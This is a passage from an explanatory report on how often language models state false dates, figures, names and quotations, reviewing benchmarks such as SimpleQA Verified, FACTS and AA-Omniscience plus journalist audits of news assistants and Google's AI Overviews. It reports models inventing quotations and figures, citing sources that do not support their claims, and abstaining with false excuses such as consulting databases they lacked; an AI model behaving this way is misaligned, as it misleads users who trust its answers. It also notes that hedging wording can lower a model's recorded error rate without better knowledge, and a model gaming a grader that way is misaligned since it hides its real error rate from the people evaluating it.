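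GPT-4's error rate ranged from 4% to 86% depending on the task, a far wider range than the one between types of fact in FactNet. A model's results in one area were also a poor predictor of its results in another. Ravichander and colleagues didn't compare dates, quantities and names within the biographies, so their results don't show which type is riskiest. The effect of the choice of task could easily outweigh a difference between types.

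They also searched large collections of training text for the sources of some errors. When models were wrong about which colleges US senators had attended, the text often contained the right information. Many of the software packages that models had made up also appeared in the text, so in those cases the models may have repeated someone else's mistake. Neither kind of error fits the theory of isolated facts, which explains mistakes about things that the training text rarely or never mentions.

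### Word by word through a biography

FactNet lacks a comparison with ordinary language, but one exists for an older model. In *HalluEntity*, Yeh, Kamachee and colleagues (2025) used 157 biographies written by GPT-3.5 that other researchers had already split into claims and checked. They matched each verdict to the relevant words in the biography. For example, in a sentence that calls Lanny Flaherty "an American actor born on December 18, 1949", they marked "American" as right and the date as wrong. They then used software to identify each word's part of speech.

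| Kind of word | Share in false phrases |
|---|---|
| Numbers | 36.2% |
| Common nouns | 33.6% |
| Proper nouns | 30.9% |
| Adjectives | 28.9% |
| Prepositions and similar words | 11.7% |

Numbers have the highest error rate, but it is less than three points above the rate for common nouns such as "actor" or "mayor". This is the only one of these measurements that compares numbers with the rest of a text. It can't separate dates from quantities, because it counts the 9 and the 1941 in "March 9, 1941" as numbers and "March" as a proper noun.

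People's names were wrong least often of all the named things, at 13.4%. Yeh and colleagues suggest this is because the user had asked for a biography of a specific person, so the model already had the name. A low error rate for copying a name such as "Maren Oduvald" from the question is weak evidence that a model would name her thesis supervisor correctly.

A word's position in the sentence made more difference than its part of speech. Only 9% of the first six words were in false phrases, compared with 25% of the middle words and 36% of the last six. Biographical sentences tend to open with the subject and end with details, so part of the apparent effect of part of speech may come from where those words usually appear.

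The researchers counted words rather than claims, so a long false phrase weighs more than a short one. That probably helps explain why most of the figures in the table are much higher than the overall share of false phrases (15%). The figures are useful for comparing kinds of words, but 36.2% is not the error rate for numerical claims.

### Dates for things that never existed

Another approach is to ask models about things that don't exist, so that any specific answer is wrong. For *PHANTOMBENCH*, Jung and Gonen (2026) created more than 62,000 names of such things by recombining parts of real names. Some are technical terms, such as "entermolecule chemistry", and others are names of events, places or creative works, such as "Battle for Wagner". They searched 3.4 billion documents and discarded any name that turned up.

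They asked four basic kinds of question about each one: whether there is anything called X (existence), what X is (meaning), when X first appeared or took place (date), and where (place). Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, judged whether each reply treated X as real. The error rate is the share of replies that did.

The newest models in the test were two of Google's from 2026, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Gemini 3.6 Flash. Here are their error rates, rounded to whole percentages:

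| Question | 3.5 Flash, terms | 3.5 Flash, named things | 3.6 Flash, terms | 3.6 Flash, named things |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | 7% | 9% | 6% | 9% |
| Meaning | 37% | 19% | 42% | 31% |
| Date | 7% | 11% | 14% | 14% |
| Place | 19% | 22% | 27% | 28% |

Both models invented meanings more often than dates, and so did most of the others. The main results cover 12 models, one of them tested at two levels of reasoning. Each was tested on both terms and named things, which makes 26 comparisons. In 23 of them, the model invented dates less often than meanings. One exception is Gemini 2.5 Flash, which invented dates for 38% of the named things and meanings for 32%.

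Jung and Gonen suggest that a question about meaning leaves more room for a plausible answer, whereas a date or place has to be specific. The names may also help, because a model can put together a meaning for "hemophilia lymphoma" from its two words, but nothing in the name points to a year.

Models invented places more often than dates in 25 of the 26 comparisons, while in FactNet GPT-4o did best on locations and worst on dates. Both results can hold because the tests measure different behaviour. In FactNet the model nearly always answered, so the test measured whether its answers were right. Here no answer can be right, so the test measures whether the model declines to give one. A model could be more cautious about dates than about places and still be wrong about dates more often when it does answer.

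Low error rates in this test can also come from too much caution. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, invented dates for fewer than 1% of the terms, but it was also among the models more likely to decline to answer questions about real things.

Some replies that count as abstentions still contain false details. The researchers read 64 such replies and found invented or incorrect information in 11. When asked where the "Delta Air train crash" had happened, Mistral 7B replied that it was not a widely known accident, then described a made-up collision at Los Angeles airport, including its date.

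The results are probably also relevant to obscure things that do exist. Across models and questions, abstention on non-existent things correlated strongly (0.78) with abstention on rare real ones, and only weakly (0.31) with that on common ones. But Jung and Gonen left out people's names to avoid privacy problems, so the results don't show whether a model would invent a birthday for a person who never lived. They also note that web search often helps, since a search that finds nothing gives the model a reason to abstain.

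### Studies of newer models

No study appears to have repeated FactNet's comparison on a leading model from 2026. Several studies have examined the errors of recent models, but they group those errors differently.

*HalluHard* (2026), which covers GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and other models, includes a comparison of programming languages. Models made the fewest errors in Python, perhaps because their training data contained so much of it. The study also measures how often models repeat a wrong reference later in the same conversation. GPT-5.2 repeated 34 of the 166 wrong references from its first answers (20%), while Claude Opus 4.5 repeated 10 of 256 (4%). A count of wrong claims across a long conversation can therefore include the same mistake several times.

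*HalluScore* (2026) groups questions in Arabic by how they mislead. Confusing wording and false premises caused errors in every model tested, including GPT-5, Grok 4 and two Claude models. This risk comes from how people phrase questions, and it could apply equally to questions about dates or definitions.

*Halluverse-M^3* (2026) separates types of error, but it measures how well models detect errors that researchers planted. Models found wrong entities most easily, had more trouble with wrong relations, and did worst on entirely false sentences. If the same holds for errors that models make themselves, an automatic checker would be more likely to miss a false claim about who succeeded whom than a wrong name.

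The closest attempt at a breakdown by type covers only one small model. In *HalluTruthQA-4K*, Bekhouche, Bouchekif and colleagues (2026) had experts check 4,000 answers by the Arabic model Fanar-1-9B and label wrong dates, numbers, places and entities separately. But they report error rates by subject, not by type of claim. History had the lowest rate, at 35.3%, compared with 47.5% for geography. If dates were the main weakness, history might be expected to have the higher rate of the two.

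Answers about history contain more than dates, though, and error rates also rose with length. Answers of up to five words contained an error 20.2% of the time, compared with 59.3% for answers of 16 to 30 words. A longer answer usually makes more claims, and one wrong claim makes the whole answer count as wrong.

### Why the results disagree

| Study | Models | What it compares | Direction of the result |
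|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues | GPT-4o | four types of fact | dates and relations wrong about twice as often as quantities and locations |
| Ren and colleagues | 25 models available in 2023, mostly small | topics of conversation | numbers and dates worst, mostly calculations and questions about the current day |
| Ravichander and colleagues | 14 models, including GPT-4 | nine tasks | very large differences between tasks, no comparison by type of fact |
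| Yeh and colleagues | GPT-3.5 | kinds of words in biographies | numbers slightly worse than common nouns, people's names low |
| Jung and Gonen | 23 models, including Gemini 3.6 Flash | questions about non-existent things | meanings usually invented more often than dates |
| Bekhouche and colleagues | Fanar-1-9B | four subjects | history lowest, Islamic knowledge highest |

The results disagree partly because the studies tested different models and defined errors differently. But even in a single study of one model, a difference that seems to come from the type of fact may have another cause.

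The biggest problem with comparing types of fact is probably that some subjects are more obscure than others. Calderon and colleagues found a 22-point gap between Gemini 3 Pro's recall of facts from the most-viewed and least-viewed Wikipedia pages, which is larger than FactNet's gap between dates and quantities. If FactNet's dates came from the lives of minor nobles and its elevations from well-known mountains, obscurity alone could have produced much of the difference.

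Rarity doesn't explain every kind of error, however. *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (2026) examines how models, including GPT-5.2, assign standard numerical codes to medical terms. Invented codes were only slightly more common for rare conditions, with a correlation of −0.04. But the study measured rarity by how often a condition appeared in 100,000 hospital discharge summaries. The code for a common condition can still be rare in ordinary text, so the models may have had little chance to learn it.

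Some types of fact also have fewer plausible answers and are easier to guess, so error rates can differ even when a model knows two types equally well. Suppose a model doesn't know 40% of the birth dates and 40% of the birthplaces that users ask for, and guesses whenever it doesn't know. Nearly all the guessed dates will be wrong, so the error rate for dates will be about 40%. If the model can correctly guess half of the unknown birthplaces from people's nationality and career, the error rate for places will be 20%.

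The same arithmetic gives a rough check on FactNet. If GPT-4o's guesses at dates were never right, its guesses at locations would have to be right about 63% of the time for guessing to explain the whole gap between dates and locations. That is plausible for countries but seems high for towns, so guessing may explain only some of the gap.

Error rates also depend on how strict the grading is. A grader who wants an exact day will reject "March 1961", while one checking a place may accept either the town or the country. Tests differ on how far off a quantity may be, so if a mountain is 2,431 metres high, "about 2,400 metres" could pass or fail. FactNet's locations may have included map coordinates, which a model could hardly match to the last digit. The error rate of 12.8% suggests that few questions asked for coordinates or that the grading allowed some rounding.

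A fairer test would ask several questions about the same few hundred people: when and where they were born, who supervised their theses, how many papers they have published and what they work on. It would include people as little known as the invented Oduvald, and it would set in advance how exact each answer had to be. It would also record abstentions separately, to distinguish a model that rarely gives birthdays from one that gives them correctly.

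## Whether models admit doubt: SimpleQA Verified and its successors

A model that doesn't know a birth date can avoid giving a false one by abstaining. SimpleQA, a test that OpenAI released in 2024, measures how often models do this. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) describe in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* how they built it. Trainers wrote short questions, each with a single answer that would not change over time, such as who received a particular engineering award in 2010. A second trainer answered every question independently, and the researchers kept only the 4,326 on which the two trainers agreed. They estimate that about 3% of these are still faulty, including one about when Richard Nixon retired from the Naval Reserve, on which reputable websites disagree.

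Trainers could add a question to SimpleQA only if at least one of four answers from OpenAI's models was wrong, so error rates on the benchmark are probably much higher than on the questions people usually ask.

Most of the test's answers are dates (32.8%), people's names (24.1%) or numbers (15.3%), and another 9.9% are places. Wei and colleagues' main results don't separate these types, so they show how often models abstain overall but not whether they abstain more on dates than on names.

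Software sorts each reply into one of three grades. This is how they would apply to a question about the birthplace of the invented hydrologist Maren Oduvald, if the right answer were Tromsø:

| Grade | Condition | Replies that would get it |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | contains the full answer and nothing that contradicts it | "Tromsø" |
| Incorrect | contradicts the answer, even with a hedge | "Bodø", "I think it was Bodø, but I'm not sure" |
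| Not attempted | doesn't give the full answer but doesn't contradict it | "I don't know", "Somewhere in Norway" |

A model can show doubt by declining to answer or by saying that its answer may be wrong. SimpleQA measures only the first, so a model gets no credit for warning the reader that a wrong answer may be wrong.

### Fewer answers, but no better ones

A year later, Haas, Yona and colleagues at Google (2025) cleaned up the test in *SimpleQA Verified*. They found that 119 of the original questions asked when various Colombian municipalities were founded. They removed near-duplicates, corrected or dropped questions with disputed answers, and balanced the types of answer so that a weakness in one type, such as dates, would not dominate a model's score. When they had to choose which questions to keep, they favoured those that three leading models had all got wrong, so the resulting 1,000-question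 test is also deliberately hard.

The table gives some of the 2025 results per 100 questions, for models working without web search. All four have since been superseded.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Not attempted | Right when it answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55 | 44 | 1 | 56% |
| GPT-5 | 51 | 44 | 5 | 54% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 19 | 16 | 65 | 54% |
| GPT-5 mini | 17 | 23 | 60 | 43% |

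The number of wrong answers per 100 questions is calculated from the published figures. Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted 98.9% of the questions and got 44.1% of those wrong, or about 44 per 100 questions asked. Claude Opus 4 attempted 35.5% and got 45.9% of those wrong, or about 16 per 100.

Claude Opus 4 made fewer errors because it attempted fewer questions, not because it knew more. If it had attempted as many as Gemini 2.5 Pro and kept its own accuracy, it would have given about 45 wrong answers, one more than Gemini. It would probably have done worse, because a model that abstains sensibly withholds its weakest answers. When researchers told GPT-5-mini to guess in the experiment described earlier, only about 9% of the extra answers were right.

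Abstaining also didn't make the remaining answers more reliable than Gemini's. When either model answered, it was right slightly more than half the time. On questions this hard, readers would have been better off without answers from either model if a false answer does more than about 1.3 times as much harm as a true one does good.

The test's headline score hides most of this. It is the harmonic mean of the share of all questions a model got right and the share of attempted questions it got right. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 55.6 and Claude Opus 4 scored 28.3, although Claude gave far fewer wrong answers. The formula also still rewards some guessing, since another guess raises the expected score if its chance of being right is more than half the current score. For Claude Opus 4, that threshold is about 14%.

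### How close a number has to be

The original SimpleQA grader wanted numbers to be correct to the last significant figure. Haas and colleagues thought this too strict for many questions, so they set a margin for each numeric answer:

| Kind of number | Margin | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Counts up to 50, and quantities that are exact by nature | none | 89 |
| Medium-sized quantities, roughly 51 to 10,000 | about 1% | 84 |
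| Larger quantities | about 5% | 12 |
| Codes, identifiers and errors in the data | not applicable | 16 |

Under these rules, an answer of 47 papers would be wrong if Oduvald had published 44, but 470 would pass if she had published 466.

The margins raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's overall score from 56.5 to 58.4, or about 20 more right answers on the 1,073 questions in the set at that stage. Only about a fifth of the questions were numeric, which implies that the model's score on those rose by roughly ten points. This is an inference from the totals, since Haas and colleagues don't give a separate score for numeric questions.

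An effect of that size could distort a comparison between types of claim. GPT-4o's error rates on dates and on measured quantities in FactNet were about 18 points apart. In SimpleQA Verified, a count of 8,333 United Nations volunteers is marked correct when the true figure is 8,282, but dates have no comparable margin, so a birthday that is one day off is marked wrong.

Some of the answers that now pass are odd. One question asks for the exact number of visitors to Edinburgh Castle in 2018. A model replied that the exact number was 2,111,532, but the reference answer is 2,111,578. The model was wrong to call its figure exact, though the difference would hardly matter to anyone planning a visit. Another question asks how long a Cape Town cycle race was in 1989. The reference answer is 105 km, and a model replied that extreme heat had led to a shorter race of 103 km. The new grader accepts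 the distance and ignores the explanation, whether or not it is true.

### When a hedge changes the grade

The grading instructions treat hedged numbers and hedged names differently. In one example, the right answer is 120,000 citations, and the grader accepts anything from 118,000 to 122,000. "100k" is graded incorrect, but "around 100k" counts as not attempted, on the grounds that it neither confirms nor contradicts the right answer. In another example, a reply that Barack Obama's child "may" be named James is graded incorrect despite the hedge.

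The grader can count a wrong number as an abstention if "around" precedes it, but it still marks a wrong name as incorrect when the answer includes "may". This is partly reasonable because an approximate number covers a range and a name doesn't. But a reader who sees "around 100k" still gets a figure that is 17% too low. If a model often wrote "around" before its numbers, its recorded error rate for numbers would fall without its knowledge improving.

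Haas and colleagues also changed how the software grades replies that offer several candidate answers. If the model picks one as the most likely, the software grades that one. If it doesn't, the reply counts as not attempted, so a model can't get credit by listing names until one is right.

As with the questions about non-existent things, some abstentions contain false statements. Asked how many years a character in the television series *Severance* had worked in his department, one model replied that the show never gives a precise number, but the reference answer is seven. Another said it could not find a Colombian footballer in the databases it had access to, although models are given no databases for the test. Haas and colleagues added examples to the grader's instructions so that it would consistently mark such replies as not attempted. That makes sense for counting abstentions, but a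 user may well believe that the show never gives the number.

The published results put unattempted questions in a column headed "Hedged", which can also mislead. The 64.5% listed there for Claude Opus 4 is the share of questions where the grader found no answer it could mark as right or wrong, not the share the model answered with words such as "probably".

### Questions that people look up

SimpleQA's trainers wrote their questions to catch models out. Another Google test, FACTS Parametric, starts from subjects that many users have shown interest in. In *The FACTS Leaderboard*, Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) chose the less common of these subjects, required every answer to appear in Wikipedia, and dropped any question that any of five open models could answer. Three people then checked each remaining question. The test has 2,104 questions.

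Cheng and colleagues also call the share of unattempted questions a "hedging rate". The figures below are again per 100 questions, and the counts of wrong answers are approximate because they are 100 minus the other two columns.

| Model | Right | Not attempted | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76 | 1 | 22 |
| o3 | 57 | 2 | 41 |
| GPT-5 | 56 | 13 | 31 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 33 | 30 | 37 |
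| Claude Opus 4.5 | 31 | 14 | 55 |

Through well-judged abstention, GPT-5 gave about ten fewer wrong answers per 100 questions than OpenAI's earlier o3, and only about one fewer right answer.

But Gemini 3 Pro gave the fewest wrong answers in the table while hardly abstaining. It answered more of these questions correctly than the other models did, though the answers to all of them are in Wikipedia. Claude Opus 4.1 abstained on 30 questions and still gave 15 more wrong answers than Gemini 3 Pro. So the lesson from Claude Opus 4 on SimpleQA Verified isn't general. A model can make fewer errors by getting more answers right or by abstaining more, and a low error count doesn't show which happened.

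Newer models did not always abstain more. Claude Opus 4.5 left about half as many questions unanswered as Claude Opus 4.1, got slightly fewer right, and gave about 18 more wrong answers.

FACTS Parametric labels each answer by type, which could in principle allow a comparison between names, dates and numbers, but the labels need checking first. For example, the answer to a question about the boxer Cristian Mijares' record is 59 wins, 9 losses and 2 draws, but it is labelled "Person".

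### The picture in late 2026

The most useful results for current models come from Artificial Analysis' test AA-Omniscience, which Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025, *AA-Omniscience*) designed to penalise wrong guesses. The first version had 6,000 questions in six fields, including law, health and software engineering. An AI agent wrote the questions from academic and industry sources (Artificial Analysis, *AA-Omniscience*). At the launch in November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that all but three models were more likely to hallucinate than to answer a difficult question correctly.

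The company replaced this version with version 1.1 in October 2026. According to Artificial Analysis (2026), the new version drops questions that had become too easy or were already public, adds new ones and rewords ambiguous ones. It has 3,000 questions, which models answer without tools. Most models score lower on it, so results from the two versions aren't directly comparable.

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* gives the exact formula for the hallucination rate mentioned earlier:

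**hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partial answers + not attempted)**

A rate of 59% therefore doesn't mean that 59% of a model's answers are false. A separate net score subtracts the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones, so it ranges from −100 to 100.

Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, at 79%, and the highest net score, at 67. The difference implies that it answered about 12 of every 100 questions wrong. Since it failed to get 21 of every 100 right, its hallucination rate is about 57% (12 out of 21). Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, OpenAI's newest models. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have rates of only 4%.

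| Model | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 4% | at most about 4 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | about 57% | about 12 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 59% | at least 12 |

The last column is a calculation. Gemini's rate applies only to the questions it didn't get right, so it answered at most about 4% of all questions wrongly. GPT-6.2 Astra is less accurate than Fable 5.2, so the share of questions it didn't get right is at least 21%. It answered 59% of those wrongly, which is at least about 12% of all questions.

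These results show that a leading model can now abstain on nearly everything it doesn't know. A year earlier, The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported a rate of 88% for Gemini 3 Pro on the first version. The change of questions is unlikely to explain a fall from 88% to 4%. However, the caution comes with less knowledge, though it may not be the cause. Only settings of Fable 5.2 have net scores above 64, so Gemini 4 Carbon can have answered at most about two-thirds of the questions correctly.

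A low rate is no sign of knowledge in itself. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the next-lowest rate, at 8%.

The rate can also rise when a model gets better. If Fable 5.2 learned the answers to all the questions it had left unanswered or answered only in part, but still made the same 12 errors, its accuracy would rise to 88% and its hallucination rate from 57% to 100%.

Two earlier versions of the model showed a milder form of this pattern on the original set of questions. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.1 was more accurate than Claude Fable 5 (67.2% against 65.4%) but had a higher hallucination rate (72.6% against 63.6%). Although the hallucination rate rose by nine points, Fable 5.1 gave only about two more wrong answers per 100 questions. It also gave about two more right answers, so the two models' net scores were level.

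Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) found that the hallucination rate of OpenAI's models fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose by four points. Whatever the exact accuracy was, the number of wrong answers must have fallen by more than 40%. Developers can therefore make a model abstain much more often without it answering fewer questions correctly.

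They also have some reason to do so. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* gives accuracy on this test a weight of 10% and a low hallucination rate a weight of 5% in the company's overall ranking of models. Most older tests, by contrast, gave no credit for "I don't know".

Artificial Analysis breaks its results down by field but not by type of claim. A model's score for law combines names, dates and rules, so it can't show whether the model is more likely to abstain on one type than another.

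### Questions about people

OpenAI has tested its models on facts about people with a set of questions called PersonQA. In the April 2025 system card for o3 and o4-mini, which reported the models' safety tests, o3 had an accuracy of 59% and a hallucination rate of 33%, compared with 47% and 16% for the older o1. OpenAI attributed both increases to o3 making more claims overall.

This is the same trade-off as in the general tests. It doesn't show that facts about people are especially risky, because PersonQA has no matching questions about other subjects, such as rivers or chemicals. PersonQA also uses publicly available facts, so a model's score on it is probably a poor guide to its accuracy about private individuals.

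In *MonperrusBench* (2026), Martin Monperrus, a computer scientist at KTH in Sweden, asked 29 models about his own life, because he could judge the answers better than any outside grader. He also had other models look for errors in the answers. The best scored 0.93 out of 1 on a measure that combines how many of the known errors a model found with how many of the errors it flagged were real. One man's biography can't give an error rate for people in general, but the method suits people so obscure that no database could be used to check the answers.

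### Doubt about the right detail

The Oduvald biography could express doubt by ending with "Some of these details may be wrong, so please check them", or by saying that she was born "probably in 1961" and stating everything else plainly. If the birth date is the detail most likely to be wrong, the second version is far more useful because it shows the reader what to check, whereas the first applies the same warning to her occupation as to her birth date.

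SimpleQA and its successors can't distinguish these, because each question asks for a single fact. The grader for SimpleQA Verified also ignores anything beyond the direct answer unless it contradicts the reference. One model, asked who governed Assam from February to May 1949, correctly named Sri Prakasa but added that he had served until 27 May 1950, a year later than the question implied. The extra date didn't affect the grade. Many of the dates and figures people read in ordinary use are extra details like this one, in answers to broader questions.

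The 2024 research offers some evidence on whether models have a sense of doubt they could express. Wei and colleagues asked models to state their confidence in each answer as a percentage. Answers with higher percentages were more often right, but the models consistently overstated their confidence. A note such as "90% sure" beside a birth date would therefore have been better than no note, but too optimistic.

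They got better results by asking the same question 100 times and counting how often the most common answer came up. For o1-preview, the best calibrated model they tested, that frequency roughly matched the chance that the answer was right. If such a model gave the same birth date in 30 of 100 replies, the date would be right about 30% of the time.

In principle, software could use this to hedge the right detail. It could generate the Oduvald biography many times, find that the occupation stays the same while the birthday changes, and mark only the birthday as doubtful. The method would miss an error that the model makes every time, such as giving someone's date of death as their date of birth.

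None of these tests checks the charge that models hedge less on figures and names than on other claims. Testing it would require long answers rather than short ones. Researchers would have to mark every hedge in a few hundred biographies, record which claims it covers, and check all the claims, hedged or not. The hedges would be helping readers if hedged dates were wrong much more often than unhedged ones, but not if the two error rates were about the same.

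## Figures and names in answers that cite sources

Web search removes nearly all of a model's errors on short questions. Haas and colleagues report that models with tools such as search score almost perfectly on SimpleQA Verified, whereas Gemini 2.5 Pro answered only 55% of the questions correctly from memory.

Models still make errors on harder questions. For FACTS Search, a companion to FACTS Parametric, Cheng and colleagues collected 1,884 questions that usually take more than one search. To answer one, a model must find the month in 2017 when the European Medicines Agency gave a special status to a drug identified only by its number in a database. Another requires adding the birth years of three Olympic boxers who aren't named in the question. The researchers dropped every question that Gemini 2.5 Flash could answer without searching, and gave all the models the same search engine.

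These are some of the 2025 results per 100 questions. The wrong answers are what remains after subtracting the other two groups.

| Model | Right | Not attempted | Wrong | Right when it answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83.8 | 4.4 | 11.8 | 87.6% |
| GPT-5 | 77.7 | 9.1 | 13.2 | 85.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73.2 | 16.9 | 9.9 | 88.2% |
| GPT-5 mini | 67.9 | 22.5 | 9.6 | 87.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.9 | 12.6 | 23.5 | 73.1% |

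On FACTS Parametric, where models answer from memory, GPT-5 mini declined two-thirds of the questions and got half of the rest right. With search, the answers it gave were right as often as those of much larger models. Claude Opus 4.5 gave 55 wrong answers per 100 questions from memory and about 10 on the search test. The two tests use different questions, so the difference doesn't show exactly how much search helps, but it is probably too large to come from the questions alone.

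Many of the remaining errors may come from the number of steps. If a model gets each boxer's birth year right 95% of the time, it will get all three right only 86% of the time, and one wrong year makes the sum wrong.

A model that searches must also stick to what it has read. In another test from the same suite, FACTS Grounding, Cheng and colleagues gave models a document and told them to answer from it alone. The prompts avoided mathematics and specialist knowledge. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, with 74%, while OpenAI's o3 scored 36%. The score covers whole responses, so one unsupported claim in a long summary probably counts against all of it. Gemini 3 Pro scored five points below Gemini 2.5 Pro on this test but 20 points above it on FACTS Search, so a model can evidently get better at finding answers without getting better at staying within its documents.

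### What journalists found in answers about the news

In February 2025 the BBC published an audit of 362 answers that ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave to questions about the news. BBC journalists found significant faults in 51% of them. According to DW (2025), almost a fifth of the answers that cited BBC content introduced factual errors.

The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, then ran a larger audit, reported in *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). In late May and early June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 questions to the free versions of the four assistants. Their journalists rated 2,709 answers in 14 languages. The table shows the share of answers with significant faults.

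| Assistant | Any significant fault | Significant sourcing fault |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |
| All four | 45% | 31% |

Sourcing faults included missing links, links to pages that didn't support the claim, and claims about sources that the journalists couldn't verify. Gemini accounted for much of the total, and the rate for the other three assistants together was about 18%.

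Part of Gemini's result may come from how the broadcasters worded their questions. In 54% of its answers, Gemini named a source with wording such as "according to CBC News", but linked to a different organisation's page or to nothing specific. The EBU and BBC suggest that the instruction at the start of each question, such as "Use BBC News sources where possible", may have prompted this. People who don't ask for a particular broadcaster may therefore see such mismatches less often.

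Journalists found significant accuracy faults in 20% of all answers, and the rate varied little between assistants, from 18% to 22%. Gemini was much worse than the others at linking to sources that supported what it said, but its claims weren't noticeably less accurate.

The BBC's share of the new answers is only roughly comparable with its first audit, partly because the BBC had switched from paid to free versions of some assistants. The rate of significant faults fell from 51% to 37%, a larger drop than chance would explain. The rate of accuracy faults fell from 31% to 25%, which could be due to chance because the BBC rated only 237 answers the second time.

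All of these products have changed since, but the EBU still cited the 2025 figures in July 2026 when it called for rules on AI-generated news, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). By then, 10% of respondents to a large international survey used chatbots for news, up from 7% a year earlier.

### Death tolls, popes and quotations

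The audit didn't count errors by type of claim, but it did rank the questions by how often the answers had significant faults other than sourcing. Of the questions about numbers, "How many people died in the Myanmar earthquake?" had the second-highest rate on the whole list, at 47%, and the one about how many countries are hosting the 2026 World Cup had the lowest, at 9%. Unlike the number of hosts, the death toll kept changing. Each question had about 90 answers, so chance can't explain a gap that large.

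Models made similar errors with recently changed facts about people. Pope Francis died in April 2025, but several answers the following month still named him as the current pope. One, from Copilot, also gave the date of his death. Search doesn't prevent such errors if the model relies on an old page or fails to apply the information in a new one to the question.

Sometimes the figures had no basis in the cited sources. When the Swiss broadcaster SRF asked what China exports, ChatGPT gave a detailed answer citing two sources, but many of its numbers appeared in neither. SRF's journalist found it nearly impossible to tell which numbers were real.

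The audit does give a separate rate for quotations, with significant faults in 12% of the 1,053 answers that quoted someone directly. Gemini's rate was 20%, and Copilot, which quoted least, had the lowest at 4%. In an answer about a strike by refuse collectors in Birmingham, Perplexity invented two quotations and altered a third, changing the union leader Sharon Graham's "savage pay cuts" to "drastic pay reductions" inside the quotation marks.

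ChatGPT attributed a description of a minerals deal with the United States as "balanced and fair" to Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. The page it cited correctly attributed the phrase to Yulia Svyrydenko, then the country's economy minister. Perplexity named five children of Vladimir Putin without giving a source for any of them. The Canadian broadcaster CBC noted that information about Putin's family is only rumour and speculation, and worried that readers would think it came from CBC because its pages were cited further down.

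### Google's AI Overviews

AI Overviews are the summaries that Google puts above its search results. In June 2026, *German Court Holds Google Liable For False AI Overview Answers* (Bonk, 2026) mentioned a recent study that had found false information in them, as well as facts that the cited sources did not support. The description fits the study in *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026). Oumi, which sells tools for building AI models and has its own model for checking claims, did the study at the request of the *New York Times*.

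Oumi entered questions from SimpleQA into Google and analysed 1,609 of the resulting Overviews. It used GPT-5 to check whether each Overview contained the right answer, and its own model to check whether the cited text supported each claim.

| Result | Share of Overviews |
|---|---|
| Right answer, every claim supported | 39% |
| Right answer, at least one unsupported claim | 52% |
| Wrong answer | 9% |

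The cited text supported 67% of the 4,876 individual claims. Even in Overviews that gave wrong answers, it supported about half of the claims.

The company also compared 158 questions before and after Google moved from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3. The share of right answers rose from 89% to 94%, a difference that could be due to chance with so few questions. The share that were right but contained an unsupported claim rose from 37% to 56%, which is less likely to be due to chance. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* gives these last two figures as shares of the correct answers, but Webb gives them as shares of all answers. Among correct answers alone, the share rose from about 42% to about 60%.

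Google objected that SimpleQA doesn't resemble what people search for and that some of its reference answers are wrong. Webb replies that Gemini models score about the same on the cleaned-up version. A more serious problem is that Google's links often lead to a particular passage, and Oumi checked the claims only against that passage. Claims supported elsewhere on the page counted as unsupported, so 67% is probably too low an estimate of how often the cited pages contain the claim.

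Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, used the full text of the pages and got a much better result. They ran 55,393 popular searches over 40 days in March and April 2026 and collected 7,583 Overviews, which software split into 98,020 claims. Another model, Grok 4.1 Fast, compared each claim with the cited pages. People rechecked 100 of its verdicts and agreed with 98.

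| Verdict | Share of claims |
|---|---|
| Supported, explicitly or in vaguer terms | 89.0% |
| Not on any cited page | 7.0% |
| Contradicted by a cited page | 2.7% |
| Cited pages disagree with each other | 1.4% |

Even 11% is probably too high a figure for unsupported claims. The researchers didn't collect pages from Facebook, YouTube and other social platforms, and many of the doubtful claims came from Overviews that cited such pages. If those pages did support the claims, the rate would fall to about 5%.

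Some of the apparent errors were numbers that had been right when Google displayed them. Only 48% of the claims about climate counted as supported, mainly because many of the climate searches were for weather forecasts. Google's temperatures and chances of rain came from live data, and the forecast pages had changed by the time the researchers saved them. Unless these cases are removed, comparing numbers with other claims in this data would make numbers look less accurate than they are.

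Xu and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.045) between the credibility of the sites an Overview cited and the share of its claims that those sites supported. A link to a respected newspaper is therefore weak evidence that the newspaper printed the figure in the answer.

### Amounts that were never in the document

In both studies of AI Overviews, the model could choose among many pages. *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails* (Li and Liu, 2026) tested a simpler task, summarising a single financial text. Half of the 240 texts contained amounts of money or other absolute quantities. The other half contained none, though some had percentages, so the model must have invented any amount it gave in those summaries.

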